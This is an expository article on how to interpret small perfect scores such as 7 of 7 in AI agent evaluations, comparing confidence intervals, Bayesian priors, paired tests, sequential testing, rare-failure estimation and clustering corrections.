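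With 15 items, the average interval coverage was 95.6 percent for Wilson, 98.6 percent for Clopper-Pearson, 69.1 percent for Wald and 69.4 percent for the ordinary bootstrap. Four variants of the bootstrap, all more elaborate, averaged between 60 and 72 percent. Agresti and Coull report a higher figure for the Wald interval at this size, 81.9 percent, because they averaged over a different mix of true rates, and the Wald interval does worst at extreme rates.

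Arawjo also tested the methods on real results by drawing small random samples from much larger sets of benchmark answers and treating the score on the full set as the truth. With 15 items, the Wilson interval contained the full-set score 96.1 percent of the time and the Wald interval 84.9 percent. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The Jeffreys interval did about as well as Wilson on average, but Arawjo chose Wilson because Jeffreys is Bayesian and the package mostly uses frequentist methods.

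### Trouble close to 100 percent

A method that scores 7 of 7 may well have a true success rate close to 100 percent, and an interval with good average coverage over all true rates can still have poor coverage near 100 percent.

Suppose the true rate is 98 percent. The chance of scoring 7 of 7 is then $0.98^7$, or 87 percent, and the Wilson interval for that score (64.6 to 100 percent) contains the true rate. Nearly all other evaluations would score 6 of 7, for which the interval ends at 97.4 percent, a little over half a point below the true rate. Coverage is therefore 87 percent. If the true rate were 97 percent, the interval for 6 of 7 would contain it, and coverage would be 98 percent.

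The binomial formula gives the interval coverage for seven episodes at any true rate:

| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 52% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 30% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 13% | 87% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7% | 93% | 99.8% |

The credible interval with a uniform prior matches the Wilson column at all five rates. The Wald interval gets worse as the tested method improves, because a better method produces more perfect scores, and each perfect score gives an interval of 100 to 100 percent.

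For seven episodes, the Wilson interval has its lowest coverage, 83 percent, when the true rate is just above 97.4 percent. With more episodes, this dip moves closer to 100 percent but stays about as deep. Agresti and Coull found minimum coverage of 83.5 percent with 10 episodes, at a true rate of 98.2 percent, and 83.8 percent with 100 episodes, at a true rate of 99.8 percent. There is a matching dip near a true rate of zero.

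The dips do get narrower as the number of episodes grows. With five episodes, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90 percent for 4.2 percent of all possible true rates. With 10 episodes the share is 1.9 percent, and with 100 it is 0.2 percent. A simulation that uses a few fixed rates can easily miss dips this narrow. The lowest coverage for the Wilson interval in Arawjo's simulations was 90.8 percent, well above the true minimum.

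The dips in coverage also matter less than the worst case suggests. If true rates are spread evenly between 95 and 100 percent, the Wilson interval for seven episodes still covers the true rate 94 percent of the time on average, because high coverage at some rates offsets low coverage at others. The Wald interval averages 16 percent over the same range.

Some jumps in coverage are unavoidable because the number of successes has to be a whole number. Brown and colleagues give an example for the Wald interval in which the true rate, in terms of successes, is 99.5 percent. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 episodes, then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. The cause is the same as for 6 of 7. The interval for a sample with exactly one failure extends just low enough to include the true rate at 591 episodes but not at 592, and about 15 percent of samples have exactly one failure.

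The dip in the Wilson interval's coverage near 100 percent matters little to someone reading a score of 7 of 7. The intervals that miss the true success rate there are too low, and they come from teams that saw a failure. After a perfect score, the main concern is a lower limit that is too high.

### Choosing between exact and approximate intervals

Whether the Wilson interval or the Clopper-Pearson interval is better depends partly on what "95 percent" is supposed to mean. In statistical theory, it means that coverage is at least 95 percent at every true rate, a standard that the Clopper-Pearson interval meets and the Wilson interval doesn't. Agresti and Coull think most people who use intervals take it to mean how often the procedure is right on average over many different problems. The Wilson interval is clearly better by that standard. With 10 episodes, its coverage is closer to 95 percent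 than the Clopper-Pearson interval's at 96 percent of all true rates.

Agresti and Coull therefore object to treating the exact interval as the gold standard. Brown and colleagues agree, and add that even people who need guaranteed coverage can get it from other exact methods that perform better. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2014) describes a trade-off and derives formulas for how much wider exact intervals are, or how many more episodes they need for the same expected width. Practitioners seem willing to accept this trade-off, as Thulin notes that exact intervals remain common in applied work despite the criticism.

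The two-sided Wilson interval for 7 of 7 starts at 64.6 percent. The exact interval doesn't start that high until 9 of 9, so it takes about two more successful episodes to reach the same lower bound.

The exact interval's extra width looks even smaller in Arawjo's results. Averaged over all the simulated pass rates and sample sizes, the exact interval was 23.0 points wide, compared with 20.9 for Wilson. Arawjo also computed an interval score, which is the width plus 40 times any distance by which the interval misses the true rate, so lower is better. Wilson scored 0.244, the exact interval 0.248 and Wald 0.441. Wilson and the exact interval are both fine by this measure, and calling the exact interval wasteful seems a bit strong.

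For perfect scores on samples of 46 or more, the exact two-sided interval is slightly narrower than Wilson's because its lower limit is higher.

Another reason to prefer the exact method for 7 of 7 is that the recommendations for the Wilson interval rest on tests of two-sided intervals, but a perfect score usually calls for a one-sided bound. Brown and colleagues point out that the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors in one-sided intervals. If the true rate is just below the one-sided Wilson bound for 7 of 7, about 10 percent of teams will report a bound that is too high, which is twice the stated error. With the exact bound, that share cannot exceed 5 percent.

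The Wilson interval is a good default for software that must handle any score, especially when someone runs many evaluations and cares about the average error. The exact bound suits a claim of "at least 65 percent" about one particular method, because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. It's best to choose the calculation before seeing the results. A team that waits until it has 7 of 7 can choose among one-sided lower bounds ranging from 65 percent (exact) to 77 percent (Jeffreys), and the published 95 percent confidence level no longer describes the procedure the team used.

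### Intervals for fewer than 15 cases

Evalstats gives no interval for 7 of 7 because it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, whichever method the user chooses.

Arawjo says the analysis needed a cutoff below which the package comes with no guarantees, and describes 15 as only loosely based on the simulations. One reason for the cutoff is that at this size it becomes hardest to limit false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. The other, from work on correcting an AI judge's scores with human labels, is that the correction can do more harm than good when there are very few labels. Arawjo adds that very small evaluations probably have problems with construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are supposed to.

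This last point is probably the best argument for a minimum. An interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. With seven cases, it may matter more whether the cases resemble real use and whether the scoring was right, and reporting "59 to 100 percent" could make the evaluation look more careful than it was. A firm minimum also gives researchers a reason to collect more cases.

The better interval formulas for a single success rate still work on small samples, so the usual statistical reason for a minimum sample size, that the formula stops working, doesn't apply to them. Agresti and Coull recommend the Wilson interval for nearly all sample sizes, and its average coverage with five episodes is 95.5 percent. They argue that with a better formula, teachers can drop the awkward sample-size rules that come with the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues tested samples as small as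 three. They declined to name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, because the answer depends too much on the situation.

A very wide interval is also useful, because it shows that seven successes are compatible with a method that fails two times in five. If the software prints no interval, the researcher may well publish the 7 of 7 as 100 percent without one. That seems worse than publishing a wide interval, particularly when no more cases are available.

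The case for a minimum sample size is stronger for comparing systems and for correcting AI judges' errors, and both of Arawjo's statistical reasons come from those uses. For a single success rate with trustworthy scores, I can't see a good statistical reason to withhold the interval.

For 7 of 7, the two-sided lower limits from the exact, Wilson and Jeffreys methods differ by at most about 12 percentage points, and all three intervals include a true rate of 80 percent. Excluding 80 percent would take 16 straight successes with the Wilson interval and 17 with the exact one.

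## Which claims a perfect small sample can support

A score of 7 of 7 supports some weaker claims, though it can't show that a method succeeds 80 percent of the time. The safest is that the method can succeed at all. If nobody knew whether an AI agent could repair a certain kind of software fault, one correctly scored repair would show that it can, without any statistics. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected system, that may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

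Repeated successes make a fluke less likely. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), which tests agents that build simulations of physical devices, cautions about its own results that three to five runs show whether an agent repeats a result, but not how often it would. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 29 percent, the lower limit of the exact two-sided 95 percent confidence interval. For 7 of 7, that limit is 59 percent.

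### Comparing two possible success rates

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one candidate rate over another. It is the probability of the result at the first rate divided by its probability at the second. For a result of 7 of 7, the ratio is 89 when comparing a rate of 95 percent with one of 50 percent, but only 3.3 when comparing 95 percent with 80 percent.

Whatever someone believed before, the ratio is the factor by which the score should change their odds between two rates. Suppose they thought a true rate of 50 percent was ten times as likely as one of 95 percent. After 7 of 7, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of 95 percent. If they had instead thought 80 percent was ten times as likely as 95 percent, the score would multiply the odds in favour of 95 percent by only 3.3, and 80 percent would still be three times as likely.

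Choosing a rate other than 95 percent doesn't help much. A result of 7 of 7 is only 4.8 times as likely if the true rate is 100 percent as if it is 80 percent, and only 1.3 times as likely at 99 percent as at 95 percent.

If episodes are independent, each success multiplies the odds of a 95 percent success rate against an 80 percent one by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so it takes 18 straight successes to go from even odds to 20 to 1. A failure divides the odds by four, which cancels about eight successes. After 7 of 7, a failure on the next episode would therefore cancel all the support the first seven gave to 95 percent over 80 percent.

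### The claim that a method never fails

Some methods might be correct by design. For example, a monitor that blocks every command outside a fixed list either works every time or has a bug. Its developer could reasonably object to an analysis that treats 100 percent as just one of many possible success rates. A uniform prior does this, and so gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly 100 percent.

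The remedy is to give the claim "this never fails" its own share of the prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to explain how scientists can come to believe a general law without checking nearly every case. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was apparently the first to turn it into a specific rule for prediction, in 1932 (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023).

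Haldane's simplest version puts half the prior on $p = 1$ and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. A method that never fails is certain to score 7 of 7. If the rate could be anything, the chance of 7 of 7 is the average of $p^7$ over all rates, which is 1/8. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor:

$$\frac{1}{\int_0^1 p^7\,dp} = \frac{1}{1/8} = 8$$

The odds that the method never fails therefore rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 8/9, or 89 percent. Laplace's rule of succession also gives 8/9 after 7 of 7, but as the chance that the next episode succeeds. With Haldane's prior, that chance is 80/81, or 98.8 percent, and the chance that the next seven episodes all succeed is 95 percent, compared with 53 percent under the uniform prior alone.

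This is the most favourable reading of 7 of 7 that has a serious argument behind it, but it depends heavily on two choices. The first is the initial probability that the method is perfect. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), which derives the same result, notes that any other weight can replace the one half. The second is which success rates to expect if the method sometimes fails. An even spread gives half its weight to rates below 50 percent, which seven successes count strongly against. But a developer who admits that the method might have a bug probably still expects it to work most of the time.

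Wagenmakers and colleagues handle this case by replacing the even spread with a Beta($\alpha$, 1) distribution, whose average is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The Bayes factor then falls from $n+1$ to $n/\alpha + 1$. If an imperfect method is expected to succeed 95 percent of the time on average, $\alpha$ is 19 and the Bayes factor for 7 of 7 is only 1.4. The table gives the probability, after a result of 7 of 7, that the method never fails, under different starting assumptions.

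| Belief in perfection before the test | If imperfect, any rate equally likely | If imperfect, 83% on average | If imperfect, 95% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| 10% | 47% | 21% | 13% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The 89 percent figure depends on a strong prior belief that the method is perfect and a belief that it performs poorly if it isn't, which is an odd combination.

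The seven episodes can't justify a strong belief in perfection on their own. Augustus De Morgan made this point in 1847, in a passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote. If people already believe that uniform laws govern nature, the first instance of something new can persuade them as much as many instances would without that belief. For a fixed list of allowed commands, a proof or a careful reading of the code could justify a strong belief in perfection, and the seven episodes would then be a check that the installed software matches the design. A 50 percent prior on perfection is much harder to justify for an agent whose language model samples its output at random. In either case, a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero.

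### Comparison with a baseline on separate episodes

Researchers often use 7 of 7 to argue that a new method beats an old one. The strength of that argument depends on how well they know the old method's success rate. If the old method succeeded in 57 percent of thousands of earlier episodes, a new method that was no better would score 7 of 7 only 2 percent of the time. If the old method succeeded in four of only seven episodes, its true success rate might be much higher than 57 percent, so the evidence is weaker.

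Fisher's exact test applies to the second case, 7 of 7 against 4 of 7. If the methods are equally good and the episodes are independent, the three failures are equally likely to fall on any three of the 14 episodes. There are 364 ways to choose three episodes from 14, and 35 of them (9.6 percent) put all three failures on the old method. The two-sided test also counts the equally extreme opposite result, in which the new method has all three failures, so the p-value is 0.19. The difference is not significant by the usual 0.05 standard.

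Comparing 7 of 7 with 3 of 7 gives a p-value of 0.07, and comparing it with 2 of 7 gives 0.02. The old method therefore has to fail at least five times out of seven for the new method's perfect score to be significantly better.

Such an experiment usually fails to detect even a large improvement. If the true success rates are 95 and 50 percent, a comparison with seven episodes per method has only about a 17 percent chance of reaching significance. A new method that never failed would raise that chance to only 23 percent, because the old one would still have to score well below 50 percent by chance. A p-value of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

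### Comparison on shared episodes

Researchers can also give both methods the same seven tasks. Each task then produces a pair of results, and the usual analysis is McNemar's exact test, which uses only the pairs in which one method succeeds and the other fails. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the test compares the number of items only the first model gets right with the number only the second gets right. If each model is equally likely to succeed where the other fails, the split should look like a series of fair coin tosses.

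When two methods are tested on the same questions, only the questions where their results differ are evidence about which is better. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) uses 1,985 questions to compare two methods of giving a chatbot a memory. The methods gave the same result on 1,473 questions and different results on 512, about a quarter of the total. At that rate of disagreement, the smallest lead the test could detect was 2.2 percentage points with all 1,985 questions and 9.4 points with 108. Seven episodes would give about two disagreements, and even if both favored the same method, the p-value would be 0.5.

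After 7 of 7, the new method has no failures, so every disagreement favours it. The number of disagreements is the old method's number of failures, $d$, and the two-sided p-value is $2 \times 0.5^d$ for any $d$ of at least 1. The table compares this p-value with the one from Fisher's test on separate episodes.

| Old method's score | Separate episodes (Fisher) | Shared episodes (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|
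| 6 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 of 7 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The p-values on shared episodes are higher, which may be surprising. *MameLoshnLM* says that McNemar's test is more powerful than unpaired tests because it controls for item difficulty. This is generally true when both methods tend to fail on the same items. But a method that succeeds in all 7 episodes doesn't show which ones were harder for it, so there is no shared difficulty to remove. A team with shared tasks still shouldn't switch to Fisher's test to get a lower p-value, because that test treats all 14 episodes as interchangeable even when the tasks differ in difficulty.

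A comparison needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and six are enough only if the team runs a single test. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), one of four planned comparisons improved six tasks and worsened none. The p-value was 0.03 before correcting for the four tests and 0.125 after. The paper concludes that the difference remains uncertain and that the result doesn't establish that the two procedures are equivalent.

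### A tie at 100 percent

Two methods that both score 7 of 7 are not necessarily equally good, and an experiment from September 2026 shows why. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate office software in which a record changes while they work. In one task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the reimbursement limit changes after the agent first sees it. The researchers ran each of ten claims twice, once with no help and once with a panel that showed the current policy again just before approval.

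Claude Opus 5 got all ten claims right both with and without the panel. The observed difference was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −28 to +28 percentage points. The two results matched on every claim, so the p-value was 1.00. The test could not have shown a significant benefit from the panel, because the model made no errors without it.

The width of the interval comes from the Wilson interval for each score. When neither side has a failure, it extends in both directions by the distance from 100 percent to the Wilson lower limit:

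$$\pm\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

With $z = 1.96$, this gives 28 points for ten shared episodes and 35 points for seven. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar tie on a larger set. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 flawed cases in one family under each of two prompts, and the interval for the difference was −18 to +18 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take 73 cases with no failures under either prompt. Before claiming that two methods are equally good, researchers should therefore say how large a difference would matter and check that the interval excludes it.

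Before the runs, Kadu and colleagues decided to treat whether the panel helped as an open question only if the agent failed at least five of the ten claims without it. They also required at least six claims that the agent got right only with the panel. Opus 5 failed fewer than five without the panel, so they made no claim about the panel's effect on it and said that this ceiling does not show the panel to be generally ineffective.

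The paper's other results support that caution. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 of 10 without the panel to 9 of 10 with it. The p-value was 0.008 for that test alone, but 0.08 after a later correction for all 12 tests in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 of 10. The interval for that improvement, 12 to 76 points, excluded zero, but the exact test gave a p-value of 0.06, one disagreement short of significance. On a different task, booking a clinic appointment whose location changes, Opus 5 succeeded on 2 of 16 bookings with a reminder to check the location and on 15 of 16 when the software displayed the new one.

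The insurance tie is easier to understand from the logs than from the scores. Opus 5 looked up the policy again after the change in all ten unaided runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in one. The panel therefore gave Opus 5 information it was already looking up. When two methods both score perfectly, a record of how they succeeded can be more informative than the success rate.

A tie below a perfect score doesn't prove that two models are equal either. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that disagreed on 241 questions of the Winogrande benchmark, with one model correct on 121 of them and the other on 120. The formula for the number of questions needed to tell them apart gives about 2.4 million. According to the paper, this figure should be read as "far beyond resolution" rather than as a precise sample size.

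### Planning a test without failures

The exact lower bound can also tell a team how many episodes to run. If the aim is to show a success rate of at least $p_0$ with error allowance $\alpha$, and the team expects no failures, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln p_0}$$

rounded up. For a target of 90 percent at 95 percent confidence, this is $-2.996/-0.105 = 28.4$, so 29 episodes.

A plan like this is strict because one failure ends it. The table shows how often methods better than the target would pass.

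| Target | Episodes, all successful | Chance of passing with half the allowed failure rate | Chance of passing with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 22% | 74% |
| 99% | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |

For the test in the first row, a method with a true rate of 95 percent, which is above the target, passes 29 of 29 only 23 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a method needs a true rate of 99.6 percent. A team that plans a zero-failure test will probably fail it unless the method's true rate is far above the rate being claimed.

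Allowing one failure makes the test longer but gives good methods a better chance of passing. The team needs 46 episodes for a target of 90 percent, 93 for 95 percent and 473 for 99 percent. With 46 episodes, the method with a true rate of 95 percent passes 32 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99 percent passes 92 percent of the time, up from 75 percent when no failures are allowed. By the normal approximation, giving the 95 percent method an 80 percent chance of passing requires about 180 episodes, with about a dozen failures allowed.

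The team has to choose the plan before it runs any episodes. Suppose it runs 29 episodes, sees one failure, and adds 17 more so that it can use the 46-episode plan. A method with a true success rate of 90 percent would pass either plan on its own no more than 5 percent of the time. It would pass the combination 7.2 percent of the time, because a method that fails the 29-episode plan can still pass the 46-episode one.

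### Passing an agent only when the evidence is sufficient

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes for developers who test an agent on small samples after each change. The agent passes if the lower limit of its Wilson interval is at or above a chosen threshold, and it fails if the upper limit is below the threshold. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the developer has to run more trials or accept the uncertainty.

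In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of its trials. The lower limit is about 79 percent with 50 trials and about 83 percent with 100, so both results are inconclusive. With 200 trials, the limit rises just above 85 percent and the agent passes. Under the same rule, a score of 7 of 7 would be inconclusive because its lower limit is 65 percent. A perfect score would need at least 22 trials to pass.

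AgentAssay compares a new version of an agent with an old one using Fisher's test or a normal approximation to it, and also requires the drop to be large enough to matter. If an agent scored 7 of 7 before an update and 4 of 7 after it, the one-sided p-value would be 0.096. The verdict would again be inconclusive, though most developers would be worried.

Running many trials can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a single check with 100 trials on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent. Evaluators can reduce this cost with sequential testing, in which they look at the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear enough.

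AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed. The developer chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, say 90 and 80 percent, and updates the likelihood ratio between them after every trial. Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.125, and each failure halves it. With error allowances of 5 percent for failing a good agent and 10 percent for passing a bad one, the test passes the agent when the ratio reaches 9.5 and fails it when the ratio drops to 1/18. An agent that never fails passes after 20 trials, but after seven its ratio is only 2.3.

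Passing this test is a weaker result than establishing a lower bound of 90 percent, which takes 29 straight successes. A pass means that the data favour a true rate of 90 percent over one of 80 percent, and a method with a true rate between the two may well pass.

For these settings, Bhardwaj says that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is at 90 percent and 34 if it has dropped to 80 percent. The second average looks too low, because the paper's own formulas give about 54 trials in both cases. That is still about half as many as the fixed test needs.

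The paper also reports experiments in which sequential testing cut the number of trials from 100 to 22. The pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, which is the easiest case for stopping early. The experiments therefore show how quickly the test approves an agent with no failures, but not whether it would detect a drop in an agent's success rate. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately damaged agents are in preparation.

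*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, says that the savings from early stopping depend on how difficult the decision is, and that stopping early is reliable only with a valid sequential rule. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't provide one because, as *CELEUS* (2026) explains, it can lose its guarantee when someone keeps checking it and uses the results to decide when to stop. "Anytime-valid" intervals keep the guarantee, typically by being wider. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the same evaluation may stop at a different point when repeated, which makes results harder to reproduce.

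The Bayesian posterior after 7 of 7 is the same whether the team planned seven episodes or stopped there because it liked the result. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this property to justify Bayesian stopping rules for language model evaluations, but warns that the decision to stop can still go wrong if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence the choice of later items. The posterior also depends on the prior.

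### Rare but serious failures

A 99 percent success rate may be excellent for an agent that drafts emails but unacceptable for one that can delete a company's records. When a failure would be serious, people usually want to know whether it will happen at all over a long period of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability this way, as the probability of no failure over the next $n$ tasks.

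Suppose a company plans to use an agent 1,000 times and wants a 95 percent chance of no failures. The agent then needs a true success rate of about 99.995 percent. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about 58,400 test episodes without a failure, or about 58 for every planned use. Scores of 7 of 7 and 300 of 300 both fall far short of this.

People may also want more than 95 percent confidence when the harm would be severe. The emergency medicine paper *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* gives quick formulas for both 95 and 99.9 percent intervals. At 99.9 percent confidence, the one-sided lower bound for 7 of 7 is 37 percent, and showing a success rate of at least 99 percent takes 688 straight successes, compared with 299 at 95 percent confidence.

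Measuring a rare failure rate is harder than putting a limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 10 percent of its value takes around 10 million attempts. They note that several models already have perfect or nearly perfect scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, which has far too few questions to reveal failures this rare.

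They solve this by looking for failures where failures are most likely. They turned school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers a program can change, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one template about juggling balls, 82 percent of the small model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method starts with random problems, shifts toward the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times. It then gives less weight to results from the problems it has oversampled, so that the final estimate applies to the original mix.

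For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer attempts than random sampling to reach the same precision. That was by far the largest reduction. Many others were between 2-fold and 20-fold, and there was hardly any reduction where failures were more common and more spread out. The estimates could still distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9 percent. On the same template, one model failed on 0.025 percent of problems and another on 0.061 percent, about 2.4 times as often.

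The method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. When a million samples contained no failures, they instead used the exact binomial upper bound of about 5 failures in a million. The method also works less well without majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and the most common answer counts.

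*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from an unsafe version of the model, altered to produce harmful outputs more often, and uses the results to estimate how often the original model would produce them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If the original model produced harmful outputs at that rate, 500 ordinary samples from it would include none 95 percent of the time.

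A third approach extrapolates from small tests to large-scale use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, and uses the trend among the riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst queries in a much larger set will be. Its forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. These forecasts are imprecise, but they are useful when the alternative is a test that found no failures and gives no indication of how rare they are.

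All three approaches use more information than a count of successes: they measure how close the model comes to failing, or identify which inputs bring it closer. A team with only seven episodes of a rare and serious kind can similarly examine each one for near misses, such as a monitor that caught the attack only at the last step. This won't produce a failure rate, but it may reveal a weakness that the score of 7 of 7 doesn't show.

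## Repeated runs and related cases

Every bound given so far for 7 of 7 assumes that the seven episodes are independent. Episodes in small evaluations are often not independent, because a researcher with few scenarios runs each of them several times or writes several versions of the same scenario. Statisticians call a group of episodes that tend to succeed or fail together a cluster.

Suppose two teams test a monitor meant to catch AI agents stealing data, and both report a score of 7 of 7. One team wrote seven different attacks and ran each once, while the other wrote one attack and ran it seven times.

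If the claim is that the monitor works across attacks, the team with seven attacks has a sample of seven, and its exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 65 percent. The team with one attack has a sample of one, so its bound is $0.05^{1/1}$, or 5 percent. The monitor might catch only one kind of attack in 20, and the team's one attack may happen to be of a kind it catches every time.

The team with one attack does have good evidence for the narrower claim that the monitor catches this attack at least 65 percent of the time. Whether seven runs count as seven observations or one therefore depends on what the team wants to claim.

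### Correlation and effective sample size

Most evaluations fall between these extremes. The correlation between two episodes in the same cluster, written $\rho$, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. For repeated runs of a scenario, it measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between scenarios:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the scenarios' success rates}}{p(1-p)}$$

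The variance of an average over $m$ episodes in one cluster has $m$ terms for single episodes and $m(m-1)$ terms for pairs. Each single term is $p(1-p)$, and each pair term is $\rho$ times that, so the variance is

$$\frac{m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. For seven runs with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 4$, so the effective sample size is $7/4 = 1.75$ episodes.

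The table puts the effective sample size into the formula for the exact bound, $0.05^{1/n}$, for seven successes in one cluster.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective episodes | Approximate lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 18% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 lowers the bound by 15 percentage points. The values between the two extremes are approximate, because the chance of a perfect score depends on more than the correlation. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 10 percent if the seven runs share a single result half the time and are independent otherwise, but 21 percent if the scenarios' success rates follow a beta distribution.

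Correlations this high are realistic for agents. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, always succeeded on about a third of one group of tasks and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, the correlation between runs of one task is about 0.67, and seven runs of one task provide as much information as 1.4 independent episodes.

Repeating the same $k$ scenarios can never raise the effective sample size above $k/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, so $\rho$ is one third. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, answering four times reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.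 Seven such questions therefore have an effective sample size of at most 21, however many times each is answered.

### Clustered standard errors

The usual correction for related cases is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed and which Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended for language model evaluations. For each cluster $c$, it adds up the differences between the scores and the overall average, which gives a total $D_c$. For $n$ right-or-wrong scores, the clustered standard error is

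$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If a model tends to get all the questions about one text right and all the questions about another wrong, the scores in each text's cluster differ from the mean in the same direction. These differences add up to large totals, which increase the clustered standard error. If the questions are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one.

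Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found that clustering by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

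Clustering can also change the conclusion of a study. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning improved a small web-browsing agent on 11 tasks, each run from several random starting points. One trained version appeared better than the original (p = 0.001) in a test that treated the episodes as independent, but the evidence was no longer convincing once the researchers clustered the episodes by task. When they repeated the training with six random seeds, the average success rate was the same as the original agent's.

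The clustered standard error for 7 of 7 is zero, whether the episodes came from seven scenarios or one. Every score equals the average of 1, so every difference from the average is 0, and so is the total of those differences in each cluster. The interval is therefore still 100 to 100 percent after clustering, with no correction for episodes that share a scenario.

A perfect score can't be used to estimate the correlation between results in the same cluster. The estimate compares the variation between clusters with the total variation, and both are zero when every run succeeds. Seven successes look the same whether the runs were independent or exact copies of each other.

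If all the runs came from one scenario, the clustered standard error would be zero even if one run failed. With 6 of 7, the individual results differ from the average, but those differences add up to zero within the single cluster. The formula estimates uncertainty from differences between clusters, so it needs a reasonable number of them.

*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) studies benchmarks that compare every pair of entries on a leaderboard, for example to count near ties. A leaderboard with 134 entries has 8,911 pairs, but each entry appears in 133 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. In simulated leaderboards with 40 entries and a known true rate, nominal 95 percent intervals calculated as if the pairs were independent contained that rate only 31 percent of the time. This fell to 16 percent with 160 entries, because the number of pairs grew much faster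 than the number of entries. Methods that allowed for the shared entries achieved 93 to 94 percent.

When every pair has the same positive result, all of Huang's intervals run from 100 to 100 percent, including those from the better methods. They contain the true rate in this case only because that rate is 100 percent. The better methods also fail the paper's check that there is enough variation to estimate, and Huang says the case does not show that they are well calibrated.

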